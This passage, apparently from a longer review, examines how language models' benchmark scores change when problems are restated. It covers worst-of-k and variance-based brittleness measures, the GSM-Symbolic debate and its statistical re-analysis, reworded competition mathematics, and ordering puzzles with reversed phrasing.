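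Yang and colleagues also point out that flip rates miss changes in probability that don't change the model's most likely answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 after an edit. In their experiments, measures that compare the probabilities themselves detected much smaller effects, but these measures require access to the probabilities or enough repeated runs to estimate them.

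### The worst and the best of several versions

When each problem has *k* versions, robust correctness is the share of problems that the model gets right in all of them, also called the worst-of-*k* score. The best-of-*k* score is the share that it gets right in at least one version. In the invented test, where *k* is 2, the worst-of-2 score is 55% and the best-of-2 score is 83% (55 + 15 + 13).

A worst-of-*k* score can only fall or stay the same as *k* grows, since each new version is another chance to fail. A best-of-*k* score can only rise or stay the same. If a model has the same probability *p* of solving every version and its attempts are independent, then

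worst-of-*k* = *p*ᵏ and best-of-*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For the model with a 70% chance on every problem, the worst-of-5 score is 17% and the best-of-5 score is 99.8%. Both scores differ from 70% only because of noise, since wording doesn't affect this model's chance of solving a problem. The model that always solves the same 70 problems scores 70% on both measures for any *k*.

These scores therefore mean little unless the paper gives *k* and the results for *k* runs of the unchanged prompt. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models' answers became less consistent as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five, and takes this as a sign that paraphrasing confuses them. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order produced almost the same decline, which is good evidence that the later paraphrases were no worse than the earlier ones. But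 consistency would also fall if a model with some randomness answered the original question six times, so the decline alone does not show that the wording caused it.

Faulty rewrites also lower a worst-of-*k* score more as *k* grows, because a correct model fails the whole problem if even one version has a changed answer.

The phrase "worst case" also has a milder meaning. A researcher can apply one kind of change at a time to the whole test and report the lowest accuracy that any kind produces, instead of taking the worst version of each problem. In the invented test this gives 68%, the accuracy on the restatements, instead of 55%. Taking the worst version of each problem is more relevant to a system that has to handle every phrasing of a question, while comparing kinds of change is more relevant to an organisation choosing one house style for its prompts.

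### Splitting the variance of a score

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, propose a measure that works for any number of versions. They record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one, in a grid with a row for each problem and a column for each version. The numbers in the grid vary for two reasons. Some problems are harder than others for the model, so the row averages differ, and some problems are right in one version and wrong in another, so the numbers within a row differ. The total variance is exactly the sum of the two parts:

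total variance = variance of the row averages + average variance within a row.

Romanou and colleagues attribute the first part to the difficulty of the problems and the second to the prompt. Their brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

In the invented test, the total variance is 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.214. The 72 problems with the same outcome in both forms have no variance between forms, and the other 28 each have a variance of 0.25, so the average over all 100 problems is 0.07. The brittleness score is 0.07/0.214, or about 33%. With two versions, the variance due to the prompt is always *U*/4.

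Romanou and colleagues applied this to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both commercial frontier models from 2025, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Their 15 changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes include typos, missing common words, stray spaces and words split or run together. The typo setting is harsh, with a 50% chance of altering each word.
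- Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context includes a persona for the model, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes to see whether the questions were still answerable, and found a problem in only five. Three experts checked a smaller sample and mostly agreed with its judgments.

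The table gives each model's accuracy on the original questions and its drop, in percentage points, for the most damaging change in each group.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
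| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing, the change closest to ordinary restatement, did little harm except to GPT-5. GPT-5's drop of 5.7 points is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4. Romanou and colleagues suggest that machine-written paraphrases may be easier for models because they standardise the language. The word-level column is biased towards larger drops because it shows the worst of six changes, while the other columns show the worst of three. Averaged over all six, the word-level drop is about 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5.

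Letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning only slightly reduced its average drop on three of the most damaging word-level changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The difference was statistically significant in a mixed-effects regression that allowed for differences between benchmarks.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, which is a reason not to read much into small gaps on a leaderboard. However, some of the models had similar scores to begin with, and Romanou and colleagues do not report how often rerunning the original questions would have reordered them.

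Some of the largest drops came from a test where the changes arguably altered the problem. On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then did not run. Splitting a function name changes what the program has to contain, whereas splitting a word in an exam question is harmless.

The brittleness score was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while on the other four benchmarks most of the variance came from problem difficulty. Romanou and colleagues think that many models have reached a similar level on MMLU and GPQA, so differences in robustness now account for more of the variation. Guessing could also raise the score, at least for the weaker models on GPQA, which consists of very hard science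 questions, because a model that guesses will be right on some versions of a problem and wrong on others.

The brittleness score is easy to misread because it is a proportion of variance. A model that is more reliable in practice can have a higher score. Suppose a second invented model gets 96 of 100 problems right in both forms and the other 4 right in only one. Its brittleness score is 51%, compared with 33% for the first model, although its results depend on the form for only 4 problems instead of 28. It fails so rarely that its results vary little, and the form accounts for just over half of that variance. *U* or *R* is the better guide to how often users will get a wrong answer.

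Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the variance they attribute to the prompt includes noise between runs, and they therefore describe it as an upper bound. The noise was probably small for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran with the randomness setting at zero, but they could not measure it for either commercial model. Running each version several times would let them separate the noise as a third part of the variance, though the experiments already took more than 1,800 runs.

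## Mathematics problems with changed names, numbers and wording

Much of the argument over restated problems concerns school mathematics, because word problems are easy to turn into templates. A study published in October 2024 set off most of the argument. It concluded that language models probably do not reason. Other researchers have since disputed its statistics and some of its test questions.

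### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 test problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 variants with new names and numbers, 5,000 in all. The templates included conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number. The researchers checked whether each template gave the original answer when they put the original numbers back in. They also read ten random variants of each problem and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved. They do not say how they chose the 100 problems, though *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a statistical critique of the study, assumes random selection.

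The researchers tested 25 models from 2023 and 2024: 21 small or medium-sized open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each model saw eight worked examples and then reasoned step by step. The researchers scored the variants as 50 separate tests, each containing one variant of every problem. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on these tests were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the model's range on the variants. GPT-4o's drop from the original problems to the variants was negligible. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) lists the study's figures for 20 of the open models, and most of their drops are between about 3 and 12 points.

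When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, scores stayed much closer to those on the original problems. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more, and changing both lowered them most. Only the name changes produce an equivalent problem, so the most direct test of restatement showed the smallest effect.

A further experiment added conditions to the problems, such as a third price band for a long phone call, and accuracy fell faster as the conditions accumulated. Another added a remark that should not affect the answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

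Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, so recalling a familiar solution did not count. They concluded that the models' reasoning is fragile and may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching". They also suspected that contamination had raised the scores on the original problems.

Even a model whose ability stayed the same would show a wide range of scores on tests of 100 questions. Suppose it had a 79% chance of solving each of 100 unrelated questions, which is roughly Gemma2-9B's average on the variants. The standard deviation of its score would be √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. Gemma2-9B's actual range was narrower than that. The particular names and numbers did matter, though, because the range would have been zero if the model had solved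 each problem in every version or in none.

The finding that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals is harder to attribute to chance, since a fair coin gives at least 21 heads in 25 tosses less than once in a thousand tries. But the models all answered the same 100 originals, so their results were not independent, as coin tosses are. If the originals were slightly easier than their variants, for whatever reason, nearly every model would do better on them.

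### A regression with an effect for each problem

Długosz and colleagues re-ran the main experiment on 20 of the open models. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost and one open model because they could not run it on their hardware. Their main statistical objection is that 5,000 variants of 100 problems carry much less information than 5,000 unrelated problems. A model that does well on one version of a problem will probably do well on the other 50 too, and an analysis that ignores this will understate the uncertainty in its results.

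They therefore used a mixed-effects logistic regression, fitted separately for each language model. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the model's probability of solving version *j* of problem *i*, then

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁*V*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ, with *u*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The random effect *u*ᵢ makes problem *i* easier or harder than average in all its versions, and σ measures how much problems differ in this way. The fixed effects β₀ and β₁ are the same for every problem. β₁ is the quantity of interest because it measures how the log-odds change from an original to its variants.

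Researchers usually report β₁ as an odds ratio, e^β₁. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio below 1 means the variants are harder. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, the ratio was 0.23. If phi-2 had a 50% chance of solving an original problem, its odds would fall from 1 to 0.23 on the variant, giving it a 19% chance. If it had a 95% chance on the original, its odds would fall from 19 to about 4.4, giving it an 81% chance. So the same odds ratio can produce very different drops in percentage points, depending on how hard the original problem was.

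Długosz and colleagues tested how far chance could explain each β₁ by resampling the 100 problems with replacement, keeping all versions of each, and refitting the regression 2,000 times per model. The *p*-value is twice the share of estimates on the less common side of zero. Their first method, a single fit with a standard formula for the error, sometimes failed to converge, and its results differed from the resampling on significance for around 11% of the estimates.

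Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants (*p* < 0.05), and none did significantly better. Even if nothing had changed, 20 tests at that threshold would produce one false positive on average. The researchers corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. This raised Phi-3.5-mini's *p*-value from 0.013 to 0.25. After the correction, only phi-2 still showed a significant change.

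That is a serious problem for any claim about a particular model, but it does not show that the other 19 models did equally well on both sets. The re-run has only 100 originals, so it can miss a sizeable drop. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by 7.1 points, from 77.0% to 69.9%, and this was not statistically significant even before the correction. Generating more variants would hardly help to detect such drops, because the comparison would still depend on the same 100 originals. However, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points.

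The re-run's scores also differed from those in the original study, by up to 22 points on the original problems and 27 on the variants. Długosz and colleagues mainly suspect that changes in the model versions caused the differences. Labelling errors may explain some of them, because for five models their comparison lists the same variant score from the original study for both the base and the instruction-tuned version.

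### Larger numbers in the variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues said they chose number ranges close to those of GSM8K so that the test would measure reasoning and not arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in GSM8K and the variants and found larger ones in the variants. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12, so the share of numbers below some cut-off differed by 12 percentage points between the sets. The difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

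They then gave each question a score for the size of its numbers,

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*),

where the sum covers every whole number written in digits. The bakery problem has a 4 and a 3, so its γ is 0.60 + 0.48, or about 1.08. With 40 trays on Monday instead of 4, it would be 2.08, because each extra digit adds 1. The score ignores fractions, number words such as "twice" and the kind of arithmetic involved, so it is a rough measure of difficulty. The second regression adds γ, shifted to have an average of zero, to the first:

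log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁*V*ᵢⱼ + β₂γᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ.

Here β₁ compares the original problems with variants whose numbers are of similar size. The table gives both results for the eight models that had shown a significant change, with uncorrected *p*-values.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio (*p*) | Odds ratio with number size controlled (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
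| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |

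Larger numbers significantly lowered accuracy for four of the eight models. For phi-2, each extra digit cut the odds of a right answer by about a quarter. When the regression controlled for number size, four models still showed a significant change between originals and variants, but again only phi-2's remained significant after correction.

The odds ratios are more informative here than the count of significant results. Larger numbers seem to explain a good part of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, whose ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, and some of the drop for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They explain none of it for gemma-2-9b or Llama-3-8B. The ratio for gemma-2b barely moved, although the result stopped being significant. So something else about the original problems made them easier for some models.

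Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic slips should not count as failures of reasoning. This objection to the 2024 conclusion seems right, but the distinction may not matter to a pupil who gets a wrong answer from a tutoring program.

### Reasoning in words or in code

If arithmetic is the weak point, a model should do better when a computer does the calculations. Długosz and colleagues tested this on the same eight models by changing the worked examples in the prompt. Two of the new formats used short Python programs as examples, and software ran the programs the model wrote. With the simpler of these two formats, phi-2 solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, so its 20-point drop disappeared. Evidently, it could set up most of the changed problems it had been getting wrong.

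Phi-2 had problems besides poor multiplication. One question was about the price of hiring a car from 3 pm to 9 pm, with the rate doubling after the first paid hour. When answering in words, Phi-2 kept doubling the price past the fortieth hour.

The other two formats kept the solutions in words but rephrased them, and one used separate headings for the given quantities and the goal. For five of the eight models, the difference in accuracy between originals and variants was no longer significant in any of the four new formats. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with one rephrased format and 16% with the other, and it often returned a blank answer. The style of the worked examples affected that model's accuracy much more than the names and numbers in the problem did.

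Newer models have less to gain from code. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on 1,000 pairs of original problems and GSM-Symbolic variants. The model either reasoned in words, wrote one program for the whole problem, or wrote a program step by step, seeing each result before continuing.

| Method | Originals | Variants | Drop in points | Right only on original | Right only on variant |
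|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step programs | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

Kutakh had expected the single program to be the most robust method, but it had the largest drop. The differences between the methods were not significant (*p* = 0.096), and the chi-squared test used assumes three independent groups, whereas all three methods answered the same questions. These results suggest that code neither helped nor clearly hurt. Haiku 4.5 can do this arithmetic without running code, and a program cannot correct a model's misunderstanding of the question.

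The drop with written reasoning is small but probably not due to chance. An exact McNemar's test on the 18 and the 5 gives a *p*-value of about 0.01. This overstates the evidence, since the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 problems and a single awkward template can produce many failures. In one such template, Allan has some corn and some cannoli and buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The code methods failed on 9 of its 11 variants, while written reasoning failed on 2. Kutakh blames the code methods, but the sentence is also ambiguous, since it could mean the cannoli Allan already had or the ones he has just bought.

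### New wording with the same numbers

When a test changes the numbers in a problem, the new problem may be harder. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, avoided this by keeping every number and the final answer. They chose 130 problems of high-school competition level, half from the MATH benchmark and half from an online archive. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each problem four times with new people, a new setting and a new letter for the unknown, and the researchers checked the 520 results by hand. The rewrites were meant to imitate how teachers make new versions of old exam questions.

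Of the 34 models they tested, 28 did worse on the rewritten problems. The median drop was about 2.2 points, or roughly three problems out of 130. A selection of their results shows how much it varied:

| Model | Originals | Rewritten | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 96.9% | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 96.4% | +0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6% | 91.2% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 84.8% | −4.4 |
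| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 79.4% | +1.8 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4% | 63.8% | −11.5 |

The two strongest models' accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 got 3 of the 130 original problems wrong and 16 of the 520 rewritten ones, an average of 4 per 130. The largest drops were in very small models with specialised training in mathematics or reasoning. Several weak models improved slightly, most likely by chance.

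Kirtane and colleagues expected no drop at all, because the reasoning stays the same. That depends on whether the rewrites really are equivalent, and their own showcase example is doubtful. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4*x* more dogs, or if *x* of Nate's dogs went to Denali. So

(16 + 4*x*) / 12 = (16 + *x*) / (12 − *x*),

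and *x* is 5. In the rewrite, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same if she acquired 4*y* more first editions, or if Bob gave her *y* of his signed copies. The answer key still has 5. But a signed copy is not necessarily a first edition. If Alice's first editions stay at 16 after the gift, the equation becomes

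(16 + 4*y*) / 12 = 16 / (12 − *y*),

and *y* is 8. A model that reads the rewrite literally would lose the mark. One faulty rewrite does not tell us how many others there are, but with a typical drop of about three problems in 130 it would not take many to matter.

The choice of rewrite may also have made the drop look larger. Kirtane and colleagues tried four kinds of rewrite on a single example and chose this one partly because the best models did worst on it. It also combines the other three.

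### Competition problems with new letters or new constants

School problems are too easy to test the strongest models well. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses much harder ones. Its benchmark, PutnamGAP, alters competition problems by changing either the names used in them or the constants. Among the 18 commercial and open models tested, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 51.5% of the original problems. Its score fell by 4.7 points with new names and by 12.9 with new constants, and smaller models did far worse.

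The benchmark's paper describes both kinds of variant as mathematically equivalent, but only the renaming tests restatement alone. If every *x* becomes a *k*, the facts, the steps and the answer stay the same. New constants usually change the answer, and they can change the work as well. For example, in the infinite sum of 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), starting from *n* = 1, each term equals 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1), so everything cancels except the first 1, and the sum is 1. Changing the second factor to *n* + 2 keeps the method, but the solver now needs an extra factor of one half and has two terms left over, and the sum is 3/4. Competition setters tend to choose constants that work out neatly, so replacing them is more likely to make a problem messier than simpler.

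The 12.9-point drop therefore reflects both any trouble o3 has with unfamiliar problems and the extra difficulty of the new ones. The 4.7-point drop after renaming is better evidence of how a problem's form affects o3. It equals about 9% of the problems o3 originally solved, a substantial loss for a change that a mathematician would barely notice. It is also a net figure, so it doesn't show how many problems o3 solved only after the renaming.

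### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in a short puzzle without making the arithmetic harder. In the puzzle, which they call the Alice in Wonderland problem, Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. *N* and *M* are both 7 or less, so the addition is trivial in every version.

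They used four pairs of numbers and asked each version of the problem at least 30 times. The June 2023 GPT-4 model was right almost every time on one pair and almost never on another. The pattern was similar whether the prompt asked the model to think carefully, left it free to answer in any way or allowed only a number as the answer. With so many repetitions, run-to-run noise cannot explain a difference that large.

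The best part of the study is its set of control problems. Each keeps the same family and changes only the question:

- "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" has the answer *N*, and tests whether the model can follow family relations.
- "How many siblings does Alice have?" has the answer *N* + *M*, and tests addition.
- "How many girls are there in total?" has the answer *M* + 1, and tests whether the model counts Alice as a girl.

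Nezhurina and colleagues found that models solved all versions of these control problems without large swings in accuracy. The third control is especially useful because it has the same answer as the puzzle. A model that passes it can read the numbers, add one and recognise that Alice is female, but it doesn't reliably take the brother's point of view. This fits the method, described earlier, of removing a suspected obstacle and testing again.

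The swings also appeared in a version of the problem about male and female friends. Reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did clearly better than ordinary ones but still fluctuated on some versions.

The puzzle shows that a model can depend on irrelevant numbers, and shows it more convincingly than GSM-Symbolic, where number size was a confounder. It is poor evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers designed it to expose the fault and a few puzzles of one type do not represent the word problems people ask about.

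### Whether the gap has shrunk

On school problems the gap is now small in percentage points. Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points on the GSM-Symbolic variants, while the 20 older open models in the re-run lost an average of 5.3. But a model that rarely fails can lose fewer points and still be just as sensitive to the change. Haiku 4.5's share of wrong answers rose from 2.1% to 3.4%, so its odds of a right answer fell to about 0.61 times their original value. The same calculation for gemma-2-9b, whose accuracy fell from 69.0% to 61.1%, gives 0.71. (Both ratios use overall accuracy, so they are not comparable with those from the regression.) By this measure Haiku 4.5 was no less sensitive than gemma-2-9b. Someone using Haiku 4.5 for homework will still see far fewer wrong answers, and the drop in points is the better measure for that purpose.

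The evidence on irrelevant remarks has changed more. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with added remarks, so the post used Opus 4.6 to write new remarks for GSM-Symbolic problems, which gave 945 usable questions. On the full set, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024, when GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was truly irrelevant and accepted only 117 of the questions. On those 117, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

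One of the rejected remarks was that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could clearly change his total. The kiwi question is a milder case, because a reader may well wonder why it mentions the five small kiwis if they belong in the total.

The improvement comes from removing doubtful questions rather than from better models, since the 2024 version of GPT-4o also lost almost nothing on the accepted questions. But a sample of 117 is too small to rule out a drop of a few points. The sample also depends on which model filters the questions, since GPT-5.5 kept 12% of them and Opus 4.6 would have kept 36%. The filter may have favoured remarks that are easy to ignore. Even so, the 2024 result on irrelevant remarks no longer looks like good evidence that models cannot reason.

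There is less evidence that the gap has closed on harder problems. Rewording high-school competition problems barely affected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while renaming alone lowered o3's score by 4.7 points on problems of which it could solve only half. These results come from different models and different kinds of rewrite, so difficulty is only one possible explanation for the contrast. None of these studies tested a model released after February 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 solve far harder mathematics than o3 did, but it is not known whether renaming still lowers their scores. Re-running the Putnam test could answer that fairly cheaply.

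## Logic, geometry and code in a different notation or vocabulary

The re-run of GSM-Symbolic could easily miss a sizeable drop, because all its variants came from the same 100 originals. A program that generates every problem from scratch avoids this limit and can also make a problem longer without changing the rule needed to solve it. Jiang and Zhai did both with their ordering problems, which probably give the cleanest evidence on restatement outside school mathematics.

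### People in a line

Each problem gives shuffled sentences about neighbours in a line of people and asks about the two people at the ends. The line lengths double from 4 people up to 1,024. Jiang and Zhai made 200 problems of each length, and half of the correct answers were "yes". To restate a problem, they randomly chose between about a fifth and all of its sentences, reversed the phrasing of those sentences ("A is in front of B" became "B is behind A") and shuffled all the sentences again.

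They tested four OpenAI models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a mini version of each) and two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The GPT-5 models ran with minimal reasoning and the Qwen models with none. The prompt asked for only yes or no, and they used the providers' default randomness settings.

The paper's sample prompt contains a rewriting error. It puts Heather in front of Charles and Charles in front of Mark, then Donna in front of Joseph, James, Andrew and Michelle in turn. Donna has to be behind Mark to join the two halves, but the prompt says "Mark is behind Donna". As written, the prompt doesn't settle whether Heather is in front of Michelle. The error must be limited to this example, because GPT-4.1 still got 84% of problems right when the program reworded every sentence, and reversing every sentence would have reversed every answer.

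The sample also shows the shortcut described earlier. Heather is at one end of the line, so the sentence that puts her in front of Charles is enough to show that she is in front of everyone. Length therefore measures how much text the model has to handle, not how many steps of inference it can make. A wrong answer at 1,024 names may only mean that the model failed to find one sentence among 1,023.

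GPT-4.1 did very well on short lines and much worse on long ones:

| Names | Original right | Restatement right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 128 | 94.0% | 92.5% | 87.9% |
| 512 | 82.0% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 1,024 | 77.5% | 68.5% | 67.3% |

At 1,024 names, the model got 56.8% of the problems right in both forms. If success on the two forms were independent, the figure would be about 53% (0.775 × 0.685). So at this length, a right answer to the original is only weak evidence that the model will also get the restatement right. Some of the disagreement between the forms is noise, but the test with repeated prompts combines all lengths, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement at 1,024 names comes from the wording.

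GPT-5-mini averaged 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the restatements across all lengths. These similar averages do not show the 32.9% presentation-dependent share reported earlier. Most of that share could be noise, because the model also gave different answers to 24.9% of the prompts that Jiang and Zhai sent twice. All six models gave matching answers less often across the two forms than on repeated prompts, by 5.9 to 11.1 points.

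Jiang and Zhai then tested shuffling and rewording separately. Reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by less than a percentage point, though this is a mild test because the original sentences were already in random order. Rewording had a larger effect. Accuracy was at or near its lowest when the program reworded every sentence, falling from 93.1% to 84.1% for GPT-4.1 and from 94.1% to 82.4% for GPT-5. These fully reworded descriptions contained only "behind", so a mixture of "in front of" and "behind" can't be the main difficulty.

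The paired tests also revealed a mistake in an earlier version of the generator, which listed the names in the same order as the line. A small model trained on those problems scored at least 99% at every length. With the names shuffled, it got only 62.3% of the originals right, about five points more than before training. Qwen3.5-27B, without such training, also did better when the names were listed in the line's order (90.5% against 77.3%).

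### The same line in other words

Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" leaves the logical problem as it was, but it changed which model did best. The table gives accuracy over all lengths:

| Model | Front/behind: original | Front/behind: restated | Left/right: original | Left/right: restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 80.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 83.8% |
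| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 86.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 70.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 64.2% | 66.1% |

On the original problems, Qwen3.5-27B moved from third to first and GPT-4.1 from second to fourth. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original left/right prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. Restating those problems raised its accuracy by almost 13 points. Testing only left/right might therefore have suggested that converse phrasing helps, while testing only front/behind would have suggested the opposite.

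Qwen3.5-27B reached 87.1% accuracy with the made-up comparisons "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than", but only 54.6% on restated problems with "vorpward" and "morpward", even though the prompt explained that one reverses the other. One possible reason is that "more" and "less" indicate the direction of the comparison even when the adjective means nothing. Jiang and Zhai do not conclude that a model can only reason with familiar words.

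Their second task, with rules such as "if *a* and *b*, then *c*", is less informative. Each of the eight models' accuracy differed by less than 2 points between the two phrasings, but the models answered between 18.0% and 31.6% of problems correctly in only one phrasing. On the original problems with 32 or more rules, no model scored more than four points above chance, so much of the disagreement probably comes from guessing. The study did not repeat prompts to check this.

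### What reasoning and training changed

The base models had to answer almost at once. Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, at four levels of reasoning effort on the front/behind problems. They reported lines of 2,048 names separately:

| Effort | Up to 1,024: original | Up to 1,024: restated | Up to 1,024: invariance | 2,048: original | 2,048: restated | 2,048: invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
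| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

With up to 1,024 names, high effort almost removed the effect of the wording. This is strong evidence against the view that such models cannot carry a rule from one phrasing to another. The effect returned at 2,048 names, and lack of space did not cause it, since no answer was cut off.

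Jiang and Zhai point out that the two halves of the table are not directly comparable because they used different kinds of rewrite. Up to 1,024 names, the effort test used the lopsided set described earlier, in which the reworded sentences all concern people at the back of the line. At 2,048 names, each sentence had an even chance of being reworded, wherever it came in the line. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 82.6% of the lopsided restatements right but 74.9% of the evenly spread ones. So the 99.4% comes from the easier kind of restatement, and the fall to 67.0% could be due to the longer line, the harder rewrites or both. Testing high effort on evenly spread rewrites at 1,024 names would help to separate the two effects.

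The 82.5% invariance for low effort at 2,048 names is misleading, although it looks like the best result in its column. κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.05. Together, these figures imply that about nine in ten of the model's answers were the same word.

When Qwen3.5-27B was allowed to reason, it often ran out of its 24,000 tokens before finishing. It was right at least 99.6% of the time when it did finish. Counting the unfinished answers as wrong, which is the more relevant measure for a user who needs an answer, lowers its accuracy to 87.0% on the originals and 79.1% on the restatements.

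Jiang and Zhai trained the small Qwen3.5-9B in two ways, with mixed results, and tested it on vocabularies it had not seen in training. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples with correct answers. The model reached 100% on the vocabularies in its training data, but its invariance on front/behind stayed between 56.6% and 58.3%, compared with 57.3% before training. It had apparently learned the particular words rather than the rule.

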